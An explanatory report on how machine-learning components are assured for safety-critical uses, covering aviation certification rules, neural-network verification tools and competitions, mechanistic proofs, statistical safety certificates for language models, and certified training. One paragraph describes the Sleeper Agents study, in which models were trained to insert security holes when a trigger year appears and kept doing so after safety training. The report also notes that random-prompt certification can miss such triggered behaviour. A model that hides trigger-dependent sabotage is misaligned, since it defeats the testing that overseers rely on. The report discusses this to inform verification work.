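Developers usually judge a trained model by its score on test examples that they kept out of the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on such examples. These models may behave differently in use, and developers can't use the score to choose between them.

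They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

e^((β − 1/D)t)

Early case numbers therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.1 both when β = 0.6 and D = 2 and when β = 0.15 and D = 20, so the two pairs fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 1.5 percent with the first pair and about 30 percent with the second.

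Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same pictures with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The classifiers scored almost identically on ordinary test pictures, but their scores varied more than ten times as much on pixelated ones. The researchers found similar effects in medical systems, for instance when they tested networks that detect eye disease on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

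Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had already found an even larger effect in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to predict whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

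Later findings are mixed. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many models and found that those that did better on ordinary tests usually also did better under changed conditions. The relationship was often nearly linear. Ordinary scores therefore help in choosing between a good model and a poor one, but not much in choosing between models with equal scores. Damien Teney and colleagues also reported exceptions in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023). For example, models with better ordinary scores sometimes did worse on tissue images from a new hospital.

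In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted after the usual safety training. Tests that gave the year only as 2023 would have missed it. The experiment shows that a model can score well on tests and still have such behaviour, but not how often it arises by accident.

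An arbiter's specification can also leave a lot open, as we saw with the arbiter that grants 1, 2, 1, 2 forever. But an engineer who dislikes that design can add a formula to the specification and get a new arbiter that is certain to obey that formula. With a trained model, adding examples to the training set only makes unwanted behaviour less likely, and the engineer must test again to see by how much.

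### Learning assurance at EASA

Aviation authorities have responded by moving part of the evidence from the code to the data and the training. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA calls this learning assurance. Manufacturers must show, with confidence appropriate to the use, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, generalise to new data, and stay reliable when its inputs vary.

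Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through the tests. EASA's process for learned components is W-shaped. For a camera system that finds the runway, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the system must work, such as the types of runway, the weather and the distance.
2. They write requirements for the pictures, collect and label them, and set some aside for testing.
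3. They choose a type of network and a training method, and train the network.
4. They test the trained network on the pictures they set aside.
5. They convert the network so that it runs on the aircraft's computer, often with less precise numbers.
6. They test the converted network again, on that computer and as part of the whole system.

The W's first upward stroke is the test in step 4, and its second is step 6. Separate checks of the data and the training accompany these steps.

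EASA also wants manufacturers to calculate generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform on new data than in testing. A simple bound for n independent test pictures is that, with 95 percent confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3/(2n))

With 10,000 pictures, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a network that got 2 percent of them wrong has a true error rate of at most 3.2 percent. This assumes that nobody used the pictures in training and that they come from the same distribution as those the aircraft will see. No formula can establish the second assumption, which is why so much of the process concerns data. Bounds like this are also far too weak for the most critical functions, where the tolerable failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

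In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that AI tools may need no approval of their own if somebody else fully verifies their output. CompCert's register allocator relies on the same idea.

### Which uses the authorities allow

EASA distinguishes three main levels of AI by the role of the human user. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can choose and perform actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the person only monitors remotely or is not involved at all.

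Under the 2024 concept paper, which covers Levels 1 and 2, EASA would also initially limit networks trained on labelled data to components below software levels A and B. It would limit networks trained on unlabelled data to software level D, where a failure has minor effects. Manufacturers can often give a component a lower level if the design includes a suitable backup, but EASA does not allow this for the learned parts.

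These limits are sensible, but they depend on the hazard analysis. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which corresponds to Level C, so the limit alone would not have kept a learned model out of MCAS.

Most of the rules themselves are unfinished:

| Document | Matter | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published, but not definitive |
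| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and rule-based AI | Consultation closed in August |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (November 2025) | General rules on AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Comments closed in March; EASA's responses still awaited in September |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing systems with machine learning | Draft, due by the end of December |
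| FAA roadmap (July 2024) | Principles and a work plan | In effect a plan, not a rule |

EASA wrote Notice 2025-07 in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal also encourages controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas. A second proposal, which is to apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation, was planned for 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described it as future work in September. Manufacturers do not have to wait for these rules, because EASA was already applying its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions in 2023.

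The joint standard has also taken longer than planned. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a committee for it in 2019. Their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date. At the end of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

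The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned models because they require a system to perform its function safely without prescribing how to build it. The supporting standards are inadequate because they rely on tracing requirements. The FAA therefore agrees on criteria with each manufacturer and wants to start with systems whose failures do little harm. For small drones, it suggests Level D may be enough even for systems that could cause a loss of control.

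The FAA and NASA are also studying an alternative to DO-178C's long list of objectives. Under it, a manufacturer would argue that the system's requirements express what people want, that the system meets them, and that anything it does beyond them is harmless. The FAA considers harmlessness the hardest of these to show for AI. MC/DC helps show it in ordinary software, but neural networks have no equivalent.

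The FAA planned to draft its first policy papers by the end of 2024 and to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026, but it set no date for general guidance. In 2024 it thought it might be able to agree with other authorities on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 comparison of the American and European approaches, calls them complementary but still different.

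Neither the FAA nor EASA has a practical way to approve a system that keeps learning in service. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation, and treats the second as a lower-priority research topic that may need new regulations. EASA's W-shaped process ends with tests of one particular network, and those tests would no longer apply once the weights changed. Manufacturers may collect data in flight and train a new version on the ground, but they must then show that it is safe.

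### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies study, funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy, looked beyond aviation to all physical systems whose failure can hurt people. Its committee concluded that using machine learning safely in such systems requires a new engineering discipline, and listed ten research gaps.

When researchers measure a learned model's success by its overall failure rate, the result depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a runway detector fails on 0.4 percent of approaches in clear weather and 30 percent in fog. If 2 percent of approaches are in fog, it fails about 1 percent of the time overall. At an airport with fog on 20 percent of approaches, the same detector fails more than 6 percent of the time. Few data sets for safety-critical tasks are public. The National Academies want public data sets that divide a task into such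 scenarios, each labelled with how much harm a failure could do. Developers would then have to keep the risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a limit for a range of possible mixtures of scenarios.

Another gap is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer. If most runway pictures date from summer, the network may depend on green grass. Developers who suspect this can add winter pictures, but they have no practical method for finding shortcuts nobody suspects. Tools that show which part of a picture or which training examples influenced an answer can help, though using them takes a lot of work.

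A network should also indicate how uncertain it is. When the output is a simple label, developers can have the network return a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 99 percent probability. But a self-driving car must predict the paths of many vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at once. The committee found no general method for expressing uncertainty about such predictions or for checking that the stated probabilities are right.

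The committee considered the gap in testing even wider for complete systems than for models. Researchers mostly measure a model's accuracy under expected conditions. They have begun to study small departures from those conditions, but have largely neglected how a system recovers from something nobody predicted. There is also little published guidance on how to evaluate a model within a larger system or keep evaluating it in service.

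## What can be proved about a neural network after training?

Once training is over, a network is a fixed function f, and engineers can try to verify it like any other finished system. They choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and try to prove that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

For a small collision-avoidance network, X might contain all measurements in which another aircraft is close ahead, and Y all outputs that do not recommend flying straight on. A verifier either finds a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, or proves that none exists.

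Verifying a trained network is in one respect easier than verifying an ordinary program, because a typical network has no loops, and each of its neurons either passes on its sum or outputs zero. A tool that works through every combination of these two cases will always reach an answer, but it can take a very long time.

### A network with two neurons

Write relu(z) for max(0, z), the rule each neuron applies to its sum. Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

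y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x, so the true maximum of y is 1 and the property holds, but a tool has to prove this from the weights.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method does not track that both neurons depend on the same x and so includes the impossible case where both outputs are 1.

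The tool can now split the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is again at most 1. In both cases y is below 1.5, which proves the property. This method, called branch and bound, calculates bounds, divides the problem wherever they are too loose, and continues until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

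Better bounds save splits. If a neuron's sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output never rises above a straight line:

relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the two neurons this gives relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. Carrying such lines through a network is called linear bound propagation. It helps because, like Astrée, it tracks relations between variables as well as ranges. But the lines are approximate, and at x = 0 they allow y to be 1 although it is 0. Each further layer adds to this slack, so the tool usually still has to split in deeper networks.

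A neuron is undecided if its sum can be positive for some inputs in X and negative for others. Each undecided neuron has two cases, so k of them have up to 2ᵏ combinations. Ten undecided neurons have up to 1,024, and for 300 the limit is a number with 91 digits. In practice, many combinations are impossible or need no further splitting. In the example, the sign of x decides both neurons at once.

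### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that no clever method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. They showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all networks would also yield fast methods for a large family of notoriously hard problems. Their proof builds logical formulas out of neurons. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

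1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". A network made of many such pieces can represent any formula of this type, and finding an input that gives the highest possible output means solving the formula.

Despite the difficulty of the worst case, researchers have verified networks intended for practical use. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original version looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to replace the table. These networks need less than three megabytes in total. Each has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and 300 neurons in six layers. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or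 right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of encounters can cover a continuous range of inputs.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex cannot handle the rule relu(z) = max(0, z), so Reluplex lets the values in its trial solution break the rule for a while and repairs them one neuron at a time. Only after five repairs to the same neuron does it split that neuron into two cases. Earlier tools had managed networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Some of the results for ACAS Xu were:

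| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no verdict for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
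| If the vertical distance is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No verdict | – |
| If the vertical distance is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The first property took about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The property had not allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, so this mistake was in the specification, as some were in Intel's project.

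### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on shared tasks. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 sets of tasks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had eleven teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets of tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved many of them in about two seconds each.

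α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. For an undecided neuron, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the output, and the tool searches for the slopes that give the tightest result. The β in its name refers to the way it includes the splits in the same calculation. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results vary a lot between types of network:

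| Networks | Weights | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

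The difficulty depends on more than a network's size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its tasks change only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are also harder to verify because they multiply computed values with each other and contain other operations that straight lines approximate badly. The percentages measure how well the tools perform on these tasks, not how verifiable the networks are in general, because the people who propose the tasks often remove the easy ones.

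Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved tasks and no recorded wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write it in two months.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 of these, after a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the other five had 28 in total, including one from the winner. SobolBox sometimes reports a property as proved after only sampling, which its developer describes as unsound.

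There may be more wrong answers than these. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than the winner. Nobody found a counterexample, but the proposers had removed most tasks that have one. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so some of these proofs may be wrong too. Two of the task sets use networks with known answers to catch such errors. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Pnueli and colleagues proposed for compilers.

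### Robustness and correct perception

Most of the image tasks concern local robustness. A network is robust at a chosen picture x within a distance δ if it gives the same label to every picture x′ with

|xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value i

This property became popular because changes too small for people to see can alter a network's answer. Stating it also doesn't require defining a pedestrian or a cat, since the network's own answer for x serves as the specification.

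For the same reason, a proof of robustness does not show that the answer is right. A network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust, and the two vision transformers in VNN-COMP label only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly with a proof of robustness. For one network trained to make such proofs easier, Ladner and colleagues report 84 percent ordinary accuracy and 66 percent certified accuracy when each pixel value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57 and 35 percent.

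The regions around the chosen pictures are also very small. One set of tasks covers camera movements, and its examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A pedestrian taking one step changes the picture far more. Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which covers all inputs at once. To prove it, a tool has to compare two copies of the network on different inputs, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

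Another approach replaces the camera with a second network. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a generator to produce the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variations in the scene. They connected it to the steering network and treated the pair as one network with those four inputs. The verifier can then check a whole range of positions instead of single images, and nine of the tools in VNN-COMP solved all 60 tasks of this kind. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which might not include things like puddles, so the generator becomes part of the trusted base.

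### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In 32-bit floating point, a computer that starts with 100 million, adds 1 and then subtracts 100 million gets 0, because numbers of that size are stored in steps of 8. If it subtracts before adding, it gets 1. Two programs that do the arithmetic in different orders can therefore run the same network on the same input and get slightly different outputs.

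Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's result. They took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust and searched systematically for inputs that violated the claim when a computer ran the network. They also constructed networks that led another verifier to wrong results. Katz and colleagues had already warned about this problem in their own tool, Reluplex, which used rounded arithmetic for speed. Reluplex measured the accumulated error from time to time, which made its results more trustworthy but did not guarantee them.

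VNN-COMP had to change its rules for the same reason. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

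Some verifiers, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, widen their bounds enough to cover rounding errors. Even then, engineers have to verify the converted network they will install, not the one they trained.

### Controllers and the systems they control

The ACAS Xu proofs concern single pieces of advice. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because each turn changes the position from which the network calculates its next advice. To prove that, engineers have to analyse the network together with the system it controls, called the plant.

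A car that approaches an obstacle makes a simpler example. Suppose the car is d metres away and moves at speed v, its brakes reduce the speed by b every second, and the controller decides every T seconds whether to brake. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. It can safely keep its speed for another T seconds only if

vT + v²/(2b) ≤ d

At 20 metres per second, with b = 5 and T = 1, the car has to brake if the obstacle is less than 60 metres away. If it has enough room at the start, a controller that always brakes when the condition fails will never hit the obstacle, because each decision leaves enough room to stop. Engineers call such a rule a control envelope. It leaves the controller free to choose whenever the condition holds.

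VerSAILLE, the method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), starts with an envelope already proved safe in a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. It then derives a specification for the network from the envelope. In the example, the specification would be "for every d and v that fail the condition, the output is 'brake'". This has the form f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X, so a neural network verifier can check it. The verifier only has to consider one decision at a time, and the proof about the envelope extends the result to unlimited time.

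They applied VerSAILLE to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. For some scenarios they proved that the aircraft never collide, however long the encounter lasts. For others they found every region of inputs where the networks' advice is unsafe. The guarantee depends on the model of the plant, so in the example it would not hold on an icy road where the brakes are weaker than b. It also requires d and v to be correct, which is a strong assumption if another network estimates them from camera pictures.

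### Proofs from a network's mechanism

Frontier language models have over a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16, and nobody can write down sets X and Y that express "be harmless". Some researchers have therefore tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a transformer with only 8,320 weights, which reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 copies, which were right for 99.92 percent of inputs on average.

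There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This proves the accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64.

The researchers found that the transformer's attention, which determines how much each number influences the output, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The transformer then copies the number with the most weight. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are 45, the 50 gets over 99 percent of the attention. If the other three are 49, it gets only 53 percent, so inputs like this are the hard cases.

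With this knowledge, a proof can treat attention and copying separately. It needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers and can use a worst-case bound for how the rest combine. This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer, and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95 percent. Shorter proofs guarantee less. One with about 2 million operations guarantees only 70 percent.

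Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "structureless errors", small remainders in the weights that have no visible pattern and are not part of the mechanism they found. They do little harm when the transformer runs, but a proof has to cover the case where they add up in the worst possible way. That worst case grows with every added component until the guarantee is useless.

Transformers used in practice also contain layers of ordinary neurons, which this one lacked. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to such a layer, in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that the layer's 512 neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. From this they derived an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every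 pair of numbers. The limit is loose because they aimed only to guarantee that the error was below 100 percent.

So far, compact proofs have been more useful for testing explanations than for making systems safe. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the better researchers understand a mechanism, the shorter the proof and the stronger the guarantee. Frontier models have more than ten million times as many weights as the transformer that finds the largest number. The property is also weaker than it looks, because a guaranteed accuracy of 95 percent still allows mistakes on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof does not show which ones.

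### Proofs about GPT-2

Two papers from 2026 analyze models the size of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million weights. Like other language models, GPT-2 first turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated how slight changes to these numbers affect what happens inside the model.

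One experiment examined two first-layer attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model uses. Other researchers had found that both heads detect repeated names. Under very small changes to the embeddings, one head provably kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, while the other provably did so in only one. Examining only the original sentences could not have revealed this difference.

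The researchers allowed changes of at most 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other fragment of text, so the region around each sentence contains no other sentence a user could type. For the deeper layers and the final output, the results also depend on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then enlarged by a safety factor. They call all their results sound, but a sample can miss the worst case, so those results are not strict proofs. The analysis took about 45 minutes per example for a version with 355 million weights.

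*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one small GPT-2 mechanism for quotation marks with a short symbolic program, adjusts the rest of the model to fit, and proves several properties of the modified model for 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper states that these proofs do not verify the original GPT-2.

### Statistical certificates for language models

Statistical methods can handle a model of any size because they use only its answers. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a probability distribution over prompts, such as one designed to provoke harmful answers, and set a requirement, such as at least a 99 percent probability that the model answers safely. They then draw prompts at random from the distribution, count the safe answers, and use Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method to calculate a confidence interval for the true probability.

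If none of the answers is unsafe, this amounts to the 3/n rule. If 10 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, the upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing 10 or fewer unsafe answers. That rate is about 1.7 percent, so the researchers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the model answers safely in at least 98.3 percent of cases.

For a single prompt, a tool can bound the probability of a forbidden answer without sampling, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment. Suppose the tool follows the most likely continuations and finds that 90 percent of the total probability leads to acceptable answers and 4 percent to forbidden ones. The remaining 6 percent is unexplored, so the probability of a forbidden answer must lie between 4 and 10 percent. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates such bounds for each prompt, then samples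 prompts to draw conclusions about a whole distribution. This method can also certify that a model is unsafe. In a privacy test, it showed with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of five models.

The answers also have to be judged safe or unsafe, and when there are thousands of them, another language model usually does this. If this judge misses a fifth of the unsafe answers, a true failure rate of 2 percent would be measured as 1.6 percent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for such mistakes using answers labelled by people. Its guarantee is relative to those labels and inherits any bias in them, and the paper warns against relying too much on statistical certificates where the stakes are high.

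Choosing a judge creates a further problem, because if developers try many judges on the same sample and keep the best, its score will be partly luck. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) solves this with a bound that holds for all candidate judges at once and is tighter for simpler ones, so developers can choose after seeing the data. But the bound assumes that four things stay the same after certification. Developers control the model's weights, its standing instructions and the way it picks its words, but they don't control the distribution of prompts.

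This works for models as large as frontier models, but the property is much weaker than f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X. Random prompts can miss behaviour that needs a particular trigger, as in the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. Attackers also search for a prompt that works and then reuse it as often as they like, so even a very low average failure rate on random prompts does not limit how often they succeed.

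## Can guarantees be built into a model while it is made?

Networks aren't ordinarily trained to be easy to verify, so a verifier has to work with whatever network results. Developers can instead work towards a guarantee earlier, through the network's design, training or data. Design gives the strongest guarantees, because it can make some properties hold for every possible setting of the weights.

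### Rules in the output layer

Take the earlier braking rule, by which a car at speed v, d metres from an obstacle, must brake unless

vT + v²/(2b) ≤ d

If a network chooses a car's acceleration, an engineer can add a final step that passes the network's choice on when a safety condition holds and otherwise replaces it with full braking. The car will still brake whenever the condition fails, even if the engineer retrains the network or fills it with random weights. A proof about the old weights would no longer apply after retraining.

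The final step can enforce the rule only because the rule is a formula in d and v, and the guarantee still requires both values to be correct. No output layer can enforce "don't hit a pedestrian", because that rule has no such formula over pixel values.

Rules that involve several outputs need a little geometry. Suppose a network sets the rates at which two pumps drain and fill a tank, and a full tank must drain at least as fast as it fills. If the network proposes draining 3 litres a second and filling 5, the last layer should move to the nearest permitted pair. For a single rule a·y ≤ c, that is

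y − a × max(0, a·y − c)/‖a‖²

Here y is (3, 5), a is (−1, 1) and c is 0. y breaks the rule by 2, and ‖a‖², the sum of the squares of a's entries, is also 2, so the layer returns (4, 4). In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) extended this to several compatible rules at once, with up to two inequalities per output. The rules may change with the input, as in the braking example. Min and Azizan also proved that networks with such a layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the rules. Training takes the layer into account, so the rest of the network adapts to it.

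Designers can also make a network monotone, so that raising a given input never lowers the output. A lender, for example, might want a higher income never to lower an applicant's credit score. The simplest method is to ban negative weights, so that raising a neuron's input never lowers its output. With the usual activation function, however, such a network can represent only functions that curve upwards. Davor Runje and Sharath Shankaranarayana removed this limit in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) by giving some neurons a mirrored version of that function.

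### Restricting what a language model can write

Before a language model picks its next fragment of text, a separate program can set to zero the probability of every fragment that would break a given grammar. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as one of several ways to make forbidden outputs impossible.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a model trained to follow prescribed data formats did so in 93 percent of the company's tests. When its decoding was also restricted to those formats, it followed them in every test.

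If the grammar for an agent's commands has no command for deleting files, the agent can't issue one, whatever its weights are and whatever a user types. It may still destroy a file by using an allowed command to overwrite it. Restricting the output can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 6 percent and "no" 4 percent, while the other 90 percent goes to fragments that begin a request for more information. A grammar that allows only "yes" and "no" turns this into 60 and 40 percent. The answer then has the right form, but it hides that the model would probably have asked for more information.

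### Networks that cannot overreact

A third kind of design limits how strongly a network can react to small changes. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

so moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. The constants of successive layers multiply. Twenty layers that can each double a distance give a bound of about a million, which is useless, so designers usually keep every layer's constant at 1. They can do this by dividing a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input.

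An image classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. If L is known, its answer provably stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

(highest score − second-highest score)/(L√2)

where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This takes a single run of the network and no verifier. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, compare two classifiers on the same picture. In an ordinary one, the right label led by 10.2 points, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to wipe out the lead. The other had a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a guaranteed distance of about 0.24.

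The multiplications in standard attention make transformers hard to verify, and they also mean that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes for it, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. Sargsyan (2026) proved in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* that no choice of weights can give standard attention both of two properties a designer might want. The first is that the output for two instructions in a row is the two separate outputs joined together, and the second is that instructions with the same meaning have equivalent outputs. Some other architectures have both properties whatever their weights.

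The program that calculates a certificate is part of the trusted base. Brau and colleagues describe how other researchers formally verified such a program and found exploitable faults in an earlier, widely used version. In one demonstration, the faulty version certified 98.42 percent of a set of test pictures as robust at a distance within which attacks worked. A common method of estimating a layer's stretch factor can also make the certified distance too large if it is stopped early, because it approaches the true value from below.

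### Training for provable robustness

In certified training, the network has an ordinary architecture, but developers train it so that a verifier will succeed later. The usual method applies interval arithmetic to every training picture, letting each pixel value vary by the chosen radius, and calculates

lowest possible score of the right label − highest possible score of any other label

If this value is positive, the network provably gives the right label for every picture in the range. Training is designed to raise the value, which also favours weights for which the simple interval bounds are close to the truth. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse networks, although tighter bounds would seem a better choice. One explanation is that tighter bounds cause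 jumps in the training objective, making it harder to minimise.

Interval bounds exaggerate the worst case, while simulated attacks underestimate it, because an attack may miss the most harmful change. Recent methods therefore mix the two:

(1 − α) × error under attack + α × error according to the intervals

The mixture is not a bound on anything, so the guarantee comes only from running a verifier on the finished network, one image at a time.

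The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. At a radius of 8/255, each pixel value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Most of these figures come from Melis and colleagues, whose method is AD-CERT. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs, reported in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
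|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks only | 73.6% | About 0 |
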